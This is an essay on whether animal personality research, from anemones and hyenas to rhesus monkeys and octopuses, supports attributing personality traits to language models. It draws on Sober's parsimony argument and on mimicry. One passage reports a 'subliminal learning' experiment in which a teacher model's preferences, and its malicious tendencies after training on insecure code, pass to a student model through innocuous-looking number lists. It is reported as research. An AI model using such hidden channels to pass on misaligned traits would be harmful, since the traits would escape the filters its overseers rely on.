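# Where the animal personality precedent breaks down for language models

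## How a personality trait is inferred from behavior

Animal personality research is the study of lasting differences in behavior between members of the same species. Biologists and psychologists have reported such differences in chimpanzees, hyenas, dogs, fish and octopuses. These animals can't describe their own traits, so researchers infer them from what the animals do. More recently, other researchers have begun to attribute personality traits to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the animal work offers them a precedent. If a hyena can have a trait it can't report, then perhaps a language model can have one too, even if its self-reports are unreliable. Whether the precedent applies depends on how the inference works in animals and what supports it.

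The beadlet anemone is a simple first case because it has only a loose net of nerves and no brain. Briffa and Greenaway (2011), in *High In Situ Repeatability of Behaviour Indicates Animal Personality*, startled 65 anemones in their tide pools by squirting seawater into each one from a syringe 2 cm away. A startled anemone pulls in its tentacles and later reopens. Briffa and Greenaway timed this response on three occasions within three weeks and found that the anemones that were slower than others the first time generally remained so. The repeatability, meaning the share of variation that comes from differences between individuals rather than within them, was 0.84.

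A chatbot could be courteous, upbeat and careful in every conversation, whoever is typing. Real models do differ in something like this way, at least in their scores on personality tests. Sorokovikova (2024), in *LLMs Simulate Big Five Personality Traits*, gave a standard personality test to three language models (Llama 2, GPT-4 and Mixtral) and found that they scored differently.

The anemone's record shows that something about the animal, or about its spot on the rock, makes it slow or quick to reopen. The chatbot's record shows only that something makes its text courteous, and collecting more courteous replies will not identify the cause. It could be a lasting tendency in the model, a standing instruction from the company that runs the chatbot, a character that the model is simulating, or the large amount of human writing in which helpful people talk this way.

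### Traits, dispositions and two senses of personality

A trait is a lasting tendency to behave, and on some accounts to think and feel, in a way that differs between individuals. A disposition is whatever in an individual makes it tend to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances. For example, a wine glass is fragile even while it sits untouched on a shelf, because of its structure.

People can use a trait word to summarize behavior without claiming that a disposition caused it. Gosling (1998), in *Personality Dimensions in Spotted Hyenas (Crocuta crocuta)*, describes traits as summary trends in behavior and gives an example of why such summaries are useful. In the 1940s, the Yerkes primate laboratories in Florida tried to avoid anthropomorphism by recording only the specific acts of their chimpanzees. After two years, the staff had a detailed log that was little help to anyone about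 to enter a cage, who wanted to know whether the chimpanzee was aggressive. As a summary, "aggressive" means only that the animal has bitten and scratched a good deal. Saying that it bit the keeper *because* it is aggressive also claims that a disposition in the animal existed before the bite and will produce others. The inference at issue is from the summary to that disposition.

Researchers disagree about what must underlie a stable difference in behavior for it to count as personality. In the behavioral sense, which most animal research uses, personality is differences in behavior between individuals that persist over time, with no claim about inner psychology. In the psychological sense, personality is differences in behavior explained by linked inner processes, such as emotion, attention and decision-making. Adolphs and Xu (2024) defend the psychological sense in *Which animals have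 personality?*. People also differ stably in running speed, reaction time, or having a limp or a tremor, but nobody calls a limp a personality trait, because biology or neurology alone explains it well enough. Adolphs and Xu think the same is true of an anemone's startle response. They would reserve personality for behavior so complex that an explanation without psychological terms would be incomplete or far too long. A stable difference in memory alone would not qualify either. On their view, humans, monkeys, dogs and probably rodents have personalities, fish and octopuses fall in a gray zone, and anemones would need much more evidence than anyone has offered.

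The disagreement is partly about wording, since both camps agree that the anemones differ and that the differences last. But wording can affect how readers explain those differences. The introduction to *Boldness is not associated with dynamic performance capacity in hermit crabs* points out that a repeatable difference does not alone reveal its causes, while a label such as "boldness" can suggest one. Readers who learn that a crab is bold will tend to picture confidence, although the data may show only that it spent a short time inside its shell. Calling a chatbot "agreeable" is likely to suggest a cause for its behavior in the same way.

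Adolphs and Xu add that a personality trait has to be stable over time, but the behavior that reveals it has to vary with the context. An extravert behaves differently when tired, in a different mood, or in different company, and is still an extravert. They suggest thinking of a trait as the shape of a distribution, with the individual's behavior across many situations spread around a characteristic center. If the spread is close to zero across very different situations, the behavior is more like a tremor than a trait, and if it is enormous, nobody can find a stable pattern. Behavior between these extremes is the most useful because they take sensitivity to context as evidence that psychological processes stand between the situation and the response. They expect open-ended social situations to be the most informative.

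Language models easily meet the sensitivity half of this requirement. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) concludes that model traits shift with the input, the style of prompting and the model's settings, and that scales built on stable structures describe them poorly. That puts the models it covers nearer the too-broad end. This doesn't quite settle the question, because Adolphs and Xu require changes that make sense across contexts, and behavior that varies widely can still follow a pattern.

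### The steps of the inference

Whichever sense a researcher adopts, getting from behavior to a disposition takes roughly the same steps:

1. Observe the same individuals repeatedly.
2. Find differences between them that last.
3. Rule out that the observers or the situation produced the differences.
4. Posit a disposition in the individual as the cause.
5. Test the disposition on behavior that played no part in finding it.

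Gosling's hyena study illustrates the early steps. Hyena experts first chose 44 traits and defined each one in terms of hyena behavior. Four observers, who had known the animals for 6.3 years on average, then rated 34 captive spotted hyenas in Berkeley on these traits. The observers worked independently, rated the hyenas in different random orders, and agreed not to discuss them during the study.

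To find real differences, Gosling first checked whether the observers agreed, and they mostly did. On a scale where 1 is perfect reliability, the median trait reached 0.71, at least as good as comparable ratings of people, and "aggressive" reached 0.90. Gosling then looked at the factor structure, the pattern of correlations that groups many items into a few dimensions. Hyenas rated high for boldness also tended to be rated high for confidence and persistence and low for fearfulness, so these traits form one factor. Five factors captured 77% of the variance: Assertiveness, Excitability, Human-Directed Agreeableness, Sociability and Curiosity. The evidence for Curiosity is weak. The observers barely agreed about which hyenas were curious (0.05) or exploratory (0.19), two of the traits that define the factor, perhaps because the hyenas differed so little in these traits. Thirty-four animals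 is also a small sample for 44 traits, and Gosling treats the five factors as the best current hypothesis until someone replicates them.

A single round of ratings relies on observers' long memories to show that differences between animals last. Better evidence comes from two sets of ratings of wild chimpanzees at Gombe National Park in Tanzania. *Personality traits, rank attainment, and siring success* (Weiss, Feldblum and colleagues, 2023) describes both sets, one made by students and postdoctoral researchers in 1973 and the other by Tanzanian field researchers in 2010. Although the two groups used different questionnaires, the scores of chimpanzees that appear in both sets correlated in ways that fit the meanings of the words. For example, "trustful" in 1973 correlated with Agreeableness in 2010 and with no other trait.

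Gosling spent much of the hyena paper ruling out artifacts. Spotted hyenas live in a strict hierarchy with females at the top, so the observers might have been rating rank and calling it personality. Rank did correlate strongly with Assertiveness (0.84), but with none of the other four factors. Females were considerably more assertive than males, yet when Gosling statistically removed the effect of sex, he found the same five factors, and 43 of the 44 traits stayed on the same factors. Neither age nor a scruffy coat made a significant difference. According to a press release, UT Austin's *Animals have personalities, emotions and thoughts just as humans do* (2001), the males were also more fearful and high-strung, which Gosling attributed to the females' size and dominance. Observers projecting human stereotypes would hardly have rated the males that way, though these observers knew hyena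 society well and could have projected what they knew.

Researchers in this field have long worried about observers influencing results. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) describes Clever Hans, a horse in the 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to cues its owner gave unknowingly. With personality ratings, the risk is instead that observers may share a theory of which traits go together and read it into the animals. Agreement between observers doesn't rule this out, since people who share a bias will agree. *Are we barking up the right tree?*, a review of the animal literature, concludes that ratings do not merely reflect such implicit theories. The Association for Psychological Science's *Our Beastly Selves* describes a more direct test, which compared how people judge dogs with how they judge other people. Caretakers projected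 their views of themselves onto animals no more than onto humans, and if anything less. Projection may therefore still affect ratings of animals, but it is not a special problem for them.

A stable situation can also make behavior consistent, and the anemones show how hard this is to rule out. At one of the two shores, Briffa and Greenaway measured the water temperature beside each animal. Temperature had only a weak effect, and individuals still differed after correcting for it. But every anemone stayed in one place during the study, and the places also differed in currents, waves, prey and predators. A slow anemone may be slow only because its spot is dangerous. Testing this would require moving the animals between places.

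No statistic can establish that lasting differences in behavior reflect a disposition. Weiss and colleagues cite an average repeatability of 0.37 for behavioral measures across many kinds of animal, less than half the anemones' figure. If consistency were enough to justify attributing an inner psychology, anemones would have one of the strongest claims in the animal kingdom, but they have one of the weakest. Psychologists read more into a nervous hyena than into a slow anemone because they already know that the hyena is a mammal, that its brain resembles a human brain in its main parts, and that it shares ancestors with humans.

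The last step is to test the posited disposition against evidence that could contradict it. Weiss and colleagues compared the 2010 ratings of 28 male chimpanzees at Gombe with records that field teams had kept for other purposes. They measured social rank from 1978–2015 records of pant-grunts, which subordinates give to dominant animals. They measured reproductive success from genetic paternity data on 55 conceptions. Males rated higher on Dominance (fearless, decisive, not dependent) held higher rank, and they sired more offspring even after the analysis controlled for rank. Males rated lower on Conscientiousness also sired more offspring. The link between Conscientiousness and rank looks weaker, with a p-value of 0.66 for the main effect in the full model.

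This is good evidence that the ratings track something real about the chimpanzees, but most of the events came before the ratings, so the ratings didn't strictly predict them. The raters had known the animals for nearly 16 years on average, and a researcher who had watched a male climb the hierarchy would presumably rate him as decisive. Weiss and colleagues point out that the questionnaire had no questions about pant-grunts or winning fights. That reduces the problem, but raters could still have drawn on their memories of those events.

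### Ratings and behavioral codings

The hyena and chimpanzee studies used ratings, and the anemone study used coding. *Rating vs. Coding in Animal Personality Research* (2010) defines rating as scoring an animal's general tendencies from experience of it, and coding as scoring what the animal does at the time in a specific context. Coding looks more objective, so one might expect it to be the better method.

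Gosling (2001), in *From mice to men*, the standard review of the field, found that most studies used either ratings or codings to compare individuals within a species. Gosling did not rank ratings below codings, and concluded that ratings are generally reliable but claimed only "some validity" for them. Some dimensions appeared in many species, but the lack of a standard vocabulary made the studies hard to combine. Gosling and Olson (2008), in *Animal Personality*, went further and judged ratings generally superior to codings.

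If both methods measured the same dispositions, their results ought to agree. *Long-term stability of chimpanzee personality* (Murray and Diaz, 2025) compared assessments of zoo chimpanzees made about 25 years apart. Codings from the first wave correlated with codings from the second, so the behavior was stable, especially sociable behavior. Trait ratings from the first wave mostly did not correlate with the later codings. Only 11 chimpanzees appeared in both waves, so the study could easily have missed a modest correlation. However, Murray and Diaz had predicted the mismatch, which they explain by saying that ratings capture traits the codings miss, such as intelligence, apprehension and gentleness. That may well be right, but the mismatch would also be expected if the ratings depended a good deal on the rater. The Gombe results are more reassuring on this point, because the ratings there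 did agree with records of behavior.

### From hyenas to language models

Human personality research mostly uses a third method, asking people questions. An inventory is a personality questionnaire in which responses to items such as "I am the life of the party" are added up into trait scores. The most common scheme is the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Psychologists derived these dimensions through factor analysis, the same kind of procedure that Gosling applied to the hyenas.

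The hyena factors only partly match the Big Five. By Gosling's rough comparison, Excitability resembles neuroticism, Curiosity overlaps with openness, and both Sociability and Human-Directed Agreeableness resemble agreeableness. Assertiveness mixes extraversion with low agreeableness, and no hyena factor corresponds to conscientiousness. Gosling's starting list included 40 terms from research on human personality, so the mismatch is some evidence that the factors don't simply reflect the vocabulary used to describe the hyenas.

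A language model, unlike a hyena, can answer a personality inventory directly, but what its answers mean depends partly on how it was trained. Developers first train a network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of human writing. The resulting base model will continue a sermon or a ransom note equally well. Further training, called post-training, turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions fairly consistently. The helpful Assistant that users meet is one of the characters, or personas, that the model can simulate. On one account, the persona selection model, post-training mainly selects this persona from the many that the base model can already produce. When a chatbot's answers score high on agreeableness, the score might reflect a trait of the network, of the Assistant persona, or of whatever character the last few lines of the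 conversation called up.

AI researchers have good reason to draw on animal research. Voudouris and colleagues argue that tests designed for humans can underestimate or overestimate the abilities of nonhuman subjects. Dogs failed an early test of whether they could keep track of a hidden object because the container used to move it distracted them, and better tests showed that they could. Language models have done badly at sums with large numbers partly because they process digits in chunks. Image-recognition systems, by contrast, seemed to see objects as people do but turned out to rely on textures and patterns, and changes too small for a person to notice could make them fail completely. Researchers who study animal minds have spent a century learning to avoid both mistakes. Much of what they learned is about method, including using several measures, suiting the test to the subject, and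 looking for cues the experimenter missed, and these methods transfer easily to language models.

When an individual animal behaves consistently, researchers conclude that it has a familiar kind of disposition. That conclusion does not transfer as easily to language models, because in animals it always depended on more than the method. Where any of that other support is missing for a model, consistent behavior is no longer good evidence for the trait, whether or not the model has it.

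Shared ancestry, similar brain systems, and independence from human descriptions support the inference from a hyena's behavior to a personality trait. Hyenas and humans have a common ancestor, so nervousness in the two species may be homologous, meaning that both inherited it. Because their brain systems are similar, researchers can look for the disposition in the brain as well as in the behavior it is supposed to explain. And when vigilance, restlessness and a high-strung manner occur together in a hyena, the animal cannot have picked up the combination from human descriptions of nervous people, whereas a language model's training begins with human writing.

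## Shared ancestry and shared brain systems

A young monkey may freeze when a stranger appears, and a child may go still and quiet in the same situation. Similar behavior can have different causes. But animals inherit the mechanisms that produce their behavior, so if two species got a behavior from a common ancestor, they probably got its mechanism too.

### Counting evolutionary changes

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists tended to treat animals as different from people. The British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan had advised them not to credit an animal with a higher mental faculty when a lower one would explain its behavior, a rule now known as Morgan's canon. The primatologist Frans de Waal objected that this caution overlooks how closely related apes and humans are. *Are we in anthropodenial?* (de Waal, 1997) describes Georgia, a chimpanzee who would fill her mouth with water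 when she saw visitors coming, mingle with her group for minutes if necessary, and then spray the visitors. A behaviorist could say that their shrieks had rewarded Georgia for spraying and that she planned nothing. De Waal thought this explanation was not actually simpler, because it requires a large mental gap between two species that separated recently. He argued that when close relatives act alike, similar mental processes probably produce the behavior in both.

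De Waal thought that observers have to know what a behavior does in the life of a species before they compare it with a human one. A grinning rhesus monkey, for example, looks delighted to someone who knows only people, but rhesus monkeys bare their teeth when they are intimidated.

In *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*, the philosopher Elliott Sober (2000) makes the argument by counting evolutionary changes. He borrows cladistic parsimony, a method biologists use to reconstruct family trees, which favors the tree that needs the fewest changes. For example, sparrows and robins have wings and crocodiles don't. If their early ancestors had no wings, a tree that groups the two birds together needs wings to evolve only once, while a tree that groups robins with crocodiles needs at least two changes.

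We can also count evolutionary changes for mechanisms. Suppose that humans and rhesus monkeys both freeze at the sight of a threatening stranger, and that humans do it because of some mechanism M, such as fear. A different mechanism A, such as a simple reflex, could also produce freezing. Suppose too that a distant ancestor of both species didn't freeze and had neither mechanism. If monkeys also have M, it could have arisen in a single change before the two lineages separated, and both species could have inherited it. If monkeys have A instead, at least two changes were needed to produce M in one species and A in the other, so the more parsimonious explanation is that both have M.

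Sober also shows when this advantage disappears. The table gives the smallest number of changes that each hypothesis needs.

| Situation | Both species have M | One has M, the other A |
|---|---|---|
| Both inherited the behavior, and the distant ancestor had neither mechanism | 1 | 2 |
| The behavior evolved separately in the two lineages | 2 | 2 |
| The two species produce the behavior with different neural machinery | 2 | 2 |
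| The distant ancestor already had A | 1 | 1 |

The argument therefore works only for homologous behavior. Some ants raid other colonies for "slaves", but ants and humans did not inherit slave-making from a common ancestor, so parsimony gives no reason to look for human motives in ants. The argument is also weaker when the two species have different neural machinery, even if the behavior is homologous. The other species' machinery might be a second way of having M or a way of having A, and the count is the same for both, so parsimony does not favor either.

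Parsimony also doesn't support attributing more to an animal than its behavior requires. Chimpanzees clearly have beliefs about things like food. They may or may not also have beliefs about what other chimpanzees believe, and parsimony favors neither answer until someone finds behavior that the simpler kind of belief can't produce.

Needing fewer changes is not in itself a reason to think a hypothesis true. Sober justifies the preference with three assumptions about evolution: an ancestor's having a trait makes it more probable that its descendants have it, no outcome is certain or impossible, and lineages evolve independently after they separate. From these it follows that

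Pr(humans have M | monkeys have M) > Pr(humans have M | monkeys have A).

Humans are more likely to have M if monkeys have it too, so M's presence in humans is evidence that monkeys have it.

If traits change at the same rate on every branch, the evidence is also stronger for closer relatives. Suppose, for illustration, that humans and chimpanzees each have a correlation of 0.9 with their last common ancestor, and that this ancestor has a correlation of 0.9 with the older one it shares with rhesus monkeys. Correlations multiply along a path through the tree, so the correlation between humans and chimpanzees is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The path from humans to rhesus monkeys is twice as long, so the correlation is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. For hyenas it would be lower still.

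None of this shows that the animal probably has the trait. In *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading* (2018), Sober concludes that de Waal was right about parsimony but that his claim about probability is doubtful. The fact that humans have a trait does raise the probability that chimpanzees have it, but the argument doesn't establish by how much. Biologists have to fill that gap by looking for the mechanism.

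### Anxious temperament in rhesus monkeys

They have done this most thoroughly for anxious temperament, a lasting tendency to react strongly to possible threats. Fox, Oler and colleagues (2015), in *Intergenerational neural mediators of early-life anxious temperament*, tested 592 young rhesus monkeys from one large family tree spanning several generations. They injected each monkey with a tracer that active cells absorb, then exposed it to a human intruder who made no eye contact. A brain scan afterwards showed which regions had been most active over roughly half an hour. Each monkey's anxiety score combined how much it froze, how much it suppressed its usual cooing calls, and its blood level of the stress hormone cortisol.

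Related monkeys had similar anxiety scores. The heritability, meaning the share of the variation that goes with genetic relatedness, was 0.29. The scores also tracked activity in several brain regions, including the amygdala, the hippocampus, and parts of the frontal cortex and midbrain. The sizes of brain regions were more heritable than their activity (about 0.5 on average, against 0.2), but size did not predict anxiety anywhere in the brain, so a brain feature can evidently be strongly inherited without predicting the trait.

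For this reason, Fox and colleagues also checked whether brain activity and anxiety were inherited together. They found this pattern in a circuit that connects the frontal cortex, a region next to the amygdala, and the periaqueductal gray, an old part of the midbrain that helps produce defensive behavior. Some of the same genes therefore probably influence both the circuit and the temperament. This evidence is correlational, but earlier experiments had shown that damage to any one of several regions involved in anxious temperament reduces anxiety without eliminating it.

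Like anxious monkeys, children with an extremely anxious temperament become inhibited around strangers and have raised cortisol. As many as half of them later develop a psychiatric disorder. *Early life anxiety in monkeys and humans correlates with connectivity between prefrontal* (2014) links early anxiety in both species to the connection between the prefrontal cortex and the amygdala. *Rhesus infant nervous temperament predicts peri-adolescent central amygdala metabolism & behavioral inhibition* reports that the link between freezing and amygdala activity was replicated at a second primate center, in monkeys that had grown up in very different conditions, though the study covered only adolescent females.

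In a larger project, Fox, Harris and colleagues (2021) tested whether the temperament lasts. *Infant inhibited temperament in primates predicts adult behavior, is heritable* uses records of monkeys that staff had tested at three to four months of age. On average more than four years later, a technician who didn't know the infant scores offered 679 of them a treat from close by while looking away. The monkeys that had been inhibited as infants were more likely to refuse it. Taking food from a stranger played no part in the infant scores, so this result is the last step in the inference from behavior to disposition. In a separate group of females tested repeatedly, 69% of those that reached a fourth test, about five years after the first, responded as they had before.

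Among 4,433 infants in the family tree, the heritability of inhibited temperament was 0.19. The researchers also sequenced the genomes of 106 monkeys and compared the results with genes that large human studies had linked to psychological traits. Genes linked to human neuroticism and depression were more strongly associated with the monkeys' temperament than randomly chosen genes were. Genes linked to human anxiety disorders were not, although that list had only 31 genes. A sample of 106 is tiny for this kind of work, and the researchers call the genetic results preliminary.

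Heritability alone would not show that monkeys and people share a mechanism, because a trait could run in families in both species for unrelated reasons. The case for a shared mechanism is good for anxious temperament because the behavior, the hormone, the brain regions and, more tentatively, the genes all correspond. Nobody has assembled similar evidence for the Berkeley hyenas. Much of the support for thinking that a nervous hyena is nervous in roughly the human way comes from studies of other mammals, which are relevant because hyenas and humans share ancestry with them.

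### Chimpanzees, mice and an unreliable gene

The biology of broader personality traits is less settled. Wilson, Weiss and colleagues (2016), in *Chimpanzee Personality and the Arginine Vasopressin Receptor 1A Genotype*, analyzed ratings of 129 chimpanzees, most of them in Japanese zoos, research centers and a sanctuary. Heritability estimates for the traits ranged from 0.13 to 0.44, with a median of 0.24. None of the ranges of plausible values included zero, but they were wide. The range for extraversion, which had the highest estimate, was 0.10 to 0.76. Wilson and colleagues knew both parents of only 68 animals. An earlier study of chimpanzees had found a heritability of 0.63 for dominance and no evidence that the other traits were heritable. It seems safe to say that related chimpanzees resemble each other in personality, but the strength of the resemblance is uncertain.

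Attempts to link these traits to a particular gene have been less successful. The leading candidate was *AVPR1A*, which affects how the brain responds to vasopressin, a hormone involved in social behavior. Chimpanzees carry a long or a short form of it. Two teams found that the gene's link to personality differed between males and females. One team, Latzman and colleagues (2014), linked the gene to dominance and disinhibition in a study of 116 chimpanzees, *Personality in Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*. Wilson and colleagues looked for the same pattern but didn't find it, even after reanalyzing their data to match the earlier work more closely. They found that chimpanzees with the long form were more conscientious, but the link was no longer significant once they adjusted for sex. They also found a link with extraversion, but it appeared in only one of their models and was in the opposite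 direction from what they expected of a gene for sociable behavior.

*Bonobo personality traits are heritable and associated with vasopressin receptor gene 1a* links the same gene to attentiveness and openness. When each new sample links a gene to different traits, chance is a serious possible explanation. This inconsistency does little to weaken the heritability findings, since many genes with small effects could make relatives alike even if each gene is hard to detect. But it shows that a biological measurement can be as unreliable as a personality rating.

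Ratings also have the drawback of starting from human trait words. Forkosh and colleagues (2019) avoided this in mice by using a computer to track behavior. They dyed the fur of male mice in groups of four, filmed them for days in an enclosure with objects to explore, and extracted 60 measures of behavior, such as speed, number of chases, and time near food. They then searched for combinations of these measures that varied as much as possible between mice and as little as possible within each mouse. They found four such dimensions in 168 mice.

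The method looks for stable dimensions, so finding some in the same data proves little. The researchers therefore tested the four dimensions in new conditions. A mouse's scores stayed fairly stable from youth to adulthood and after the researchers moved it into a group of strangers. Intermediate to strong versions of the same dimensions appeared in a different enclosure. The scores also accounted for some of the variation in gene expression (which genes are active and how strongly) in three brain regions of 32 mice. The dimensions that a more common statistical method found in the same behavior accounted for this variation no better than chance.

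These results support the inference that consistent behavior reflects something lasting in the animal, although gene expression could partly result from how a mouse lives. They don't establish what to call the four dimensions, because a dimension may have a basis in the brain and still match no human trait.

### Panksepp's emotional systems

To explain why mammals might share familiar traits, the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp (1998) argued in *Affective Neuroscience* that all mammals inherit a small set of emotional systems that lie mostly beneath the cortex. He later counted seven and wrote their names in capitals to distinguish them from the everyday words: SEEKING, RAGE, FEAR, LUST, CARE, PANIC (or GRIEF) and PLAY. Mild electrical stimulation of the right spot deep in the brain makes an animal produce a complete emotional response, such as attacking or trying to flee. Animals will also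 work to switch some kinds of stimulation on and others off, which Panksepp took as evidence that they feel good or bad. Young rats still play after surgeons have removed their cortex.

On this theory, personality differs between individuals partly because the systems differ in strength. An animal or person with an easily triggered FEAR system will be timid in many situations. Panksepp and his collaborators wrote a questionnaire for people with a scale for most of the systems. Scores for PLAY correlated with extraversion, SEEKING with openness, CARE with agreeableness, and FEAR, sadness and anger with neuroticism. These correlations are weaker evidence than the stimulation experiments because they compare one set of self-reports with another, and people who describe themselves as worriers on one questionnaire will naturally do so on the next.

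Budaev (2000), in *The dimensions of personality in humans and other animals*, reaches a compatible view from the animal behavior literature. He finds that extraversion and neuroticism recur across species more clearly than other dimensions, and he attributes this mostly to physiological, genetic and cognitive mechanisms that constrain how far evolution can change behavior. Narrower traits depend more on the species and situation.

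In *Rethinking the Emotional Brain* (2012), the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux disputes that shared brain circuits imply shared emotions. He accepts that mammals share what he calls survival circuits, which detect threats and organize the response. But people can respond to a threat before they feel afraid, or without feeling afraid at all. In his view, the conscious feeling of fear requires more than the survival circuit, so finding the circuit in a rat doesn't show that the rat feels what a frightened person feels.

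How much LeDoux's objection matters depends on what a trait includes. If an anxious temperament is a lasting readiness to detect threats and defend against them, the objection barely applies, and the rhesus evidence stands. If the trait also includes feeling anxious, the shared circuit supports only part of the attribution. The psychological sense of personality falls between these two, since it requires inner processes such as emotion but doesn't explicitly require them to be conscious.

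### Why the argument does not reach language models

A language model shares no ancestry with animals. It has no ancestor that froze in front of predators, and it has no amygdala or cortisol. The rhesus studies therefore give considerable support to describing a hyena as nervous, but none to describing a model that way when it writes "I'm nervous about this." Sober briefly considers computers and reaches a similar conclusion. We share no ancestors with computers, and we build them to produce certain behavior, so their success in producing it is arguably no reason to think their internal mechanisms resemble ours.

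Sober's argument offers a better reply than the fact that artificial neural networks are loosely modeled on brains. Strictly, it needs only a common cause that makes two individuals likely to have the same mechanism, and that cause need not be shared ancestry. He gives learning as an example. Students resemble their teachers, so two students of the same teacher will tend to resemble each other. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, which may make them likely to share mechanisms with humans, as genes do for monkeys.

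The trouble is what the writing passes on. Genes help to build the mechanism, and the mechanism then produces the behavior. Training on text begins at the other end, with the behavior. Imagine that the people who wrote the training text had produced exactly the same words by some mechanism A instead of M. Developers who trained a model on those words in the same way would have got the same model. So once the text is fixed, the mechanism in the writers makes no further difference:

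Pr(model has M | this text, writers have M) = Pr(model has M | this text, writers have A).

In the corresponding comparison for monkeys and humans, the two sides were unequal, which made the human case evidence about the monkey. For language models the two sides are equal, so the human case is not evidence in the same way. Similarly, in mimicry, one species comes to look like another without having what that look normally indicates.

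Having something that works like nervousness may be the best way to predict what nervous people write. If so, training might build a mechanism similar to the human one from the patterns that the human mechanism left in the text. Researchers would have to test this hypothesis on the model, whereas with a chimpanzee they can reasonably assume a similar mechanism because of shared ancestry. They have begun to look, and have found directions in models' internal activity that correspond to traits, which is evidence that doesn't depend on common descent.

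The missing ancestry removes support for the inference's conclusion without showing that the conclusion is false. Sober's 2018 paper separates two versions of Ockham's razor that people often confuse. Sober accepts the razor of silence, which is to stay agnostic about a thing when you have no evidence for it, and rejects the razor of denial, which is to conclude that it doesn't exist. The lack of common descent is therefore a reason to stop treating a chatbot's nervous-sounding sentences as evidence of human-like nervousness, but it isn't evidence that the chatbot has no traits.

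### The octopus reply

Researchers also attribute traits to animals whose nervous systems are very unlike ours. Budaev mentions work that applied the word "personality" to guppies and octopuses. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was probably a small worm-like creature that lived more than 500 million years ago, and most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms. If an octopus can be bold, then having traits doesn't require a human-like brain, and lacking one shouldn't rule out traits in a language model.

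This reply succeeds for the behavioral sense of personality, which requires only lasting differences between individuals. An octopus can have personality in this sense, and so can an anemone, which has no brain. If researchers can settle what counts as an individual model and show that individuals differ stably, they can attribute this kind of personality to models without appealing to evolution.

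The psychological sense is harder to apply to octopuses. Adolphs and Xu, who defend it, leave them in a gray zone, and Sober's count gives a reason to hesitate. If octopus boldness evolved separately from human boldness and uses different brain systems, then two rows of the table apply and parsimony favors neither hypothesis. An octopus may still have something like human boldness, since very different physical systems might realize the same mental state, but the evidence would have to come from studying octopuses. Defenders of model personality need a precedent in which human-like psychology is confidently attributed to a creature with a nervous system very different from ours, and there isn't one yet.

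Even so, an octopus has more in common with other animals than a language model does. Like a fish or a monkey, it has one body to keep alive and must risk being eaten in order to feed. Natural selection may have given distantly related species similar ways of balancing food against danger, so this shared problem is another possible common cause. Sober's own example of a common environmental cause is influenza, which a person is more likely to have if an unrelated neighbor has it. Training instead rewards language models for text that matches what people wrote or that people prefer, which a model can produce without ever having been at risk. Language models are also trained on descriptions of bold people, which an octopus has never read.

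### Lineages of models

Language models do have ancestors of a different kind. Developers can make many assistants from one base model and train new versions from old ones. Models with the same parent start as exact copies, with identical weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what a model writes. In some ways, this makes them more closely related than two monkeys from the same family.

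An experiment in *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) shows that this kind of kinship matters. The researchers instructed one copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format, then trained another copy, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student named the owl as its favorite animal about 12% of the time before training and about 60% of the time afterwards, although the lists never mentioned owls or any other animal. Numbers from a teacher with no special fondness for owls did not have this effect.

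Harmful tendencies passed from teacher to student in the same way. The researchers trained a teacher to write insecure computer code, which was known to make a model give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. They removed those with bad associations, such as 666, from the numbers it generated. A student trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful answers to roughly one in ten ordinary questions, while the control models almost never did.

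Several results suggest that the number lists don't contain a hidden code for "owl" that a clever reader could find. When the researchers showed the lists to a model in a prompt, without training it on them, the model's preferences didn't shift. More important, the effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, though it did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly began from the same initial weights. This pattern fits a signal that depends on shared initial weights, since a code in the numbers should work on any capable student.

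The researchers also have a mathematical explanation. Suppose teacher and student begin with the same weights, and training has moved the teacher a small step away. If the student then takes a small enough training step to imitate the teacher's output on any material, its weights can't move away from the teacher's and will generally move towards them. The subject of the material doesn't matter, because the model uses the same weights for everything it does. The proof covers only tiny steps, and real training takes many larger ones. But the researchers saw the same pattern in a small network for recognizing handwritten digits. A student trained on a teacher's responses to images of pure noise, using outputs that had nothing to do with digits, learned to recognize more than half of the digits correctly, but only when the two networks had started with the same weights.

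Something like Sober's argument therefore works between related models, with the shared starting weights as the common ancestor. If researchers find the mechanism that makes one assistant overly cautious, and a second assistant from the same base model is cautious in the same way, the first is evidence about the second, just as one monkey's amygdala is evidence about another's. This evidence will weaken as further training makes the two models less alike. It also doesn't establish whether the shared mechanism counts as a personality trait, since a preference for owls in answers to short questions is much narrower than a temperament.

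Subliminal learning provides no such link between people and models. A person and a model don't share starting weights, so training a model to imitate a person's output doesn't move it towards that person's brain in the way the proof describes. If someone who loves owls wrote out 10,000 lists of random numbers, there would be no reason to expect a model trained on them to come to prefer owls. Even two different language models are usually too distantly related for the effect to work. A model can pick up a fondness for owls from human writing, but only from what people wrote about owls.

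## Behavior copied from human text

When a person writes "I adore owls," the sentence is good evidence that the person is fond of owls. A language model trained on thousands of such sentences can write another, and could probably do so without having anything like a fondness for owls. Biologists face a similar problem with animals that look or sound like other species. Philosophers have compared AI systems to these animals to work out when human-like behavior is evidence about what a system is like inside.

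### The four parts of mimicry

Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, break mimicry down into four parts. An original has a sign that is easy to observe. The sign normally indicates a further feature of the original that is harder to observe. A mimic has a copy of the sign. Finally, a receiver takes the sign to indicate the feature in the original, and the receiver's reaction explains why the mimic has the copy. (Biologists call the original the "model", which has nothing to do with language models.)

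The viceroy butterfly, for example, resembles the monarch, which is toxic. The monarch's wing pattern is the sign, its toxicity is the feature, and a bird is the receiver. Birds that avoid monarchs also leave viceroys alone, so viceroys that looked more like monarchs survived better and the pattern spread. This explanation doesn't depend on the viceroy's own chemistry, so the pattern alone gives no reason to think that a viceroy is toxic. Viceroys may be toxic to some predators, but biologists need other evidence to establish that.

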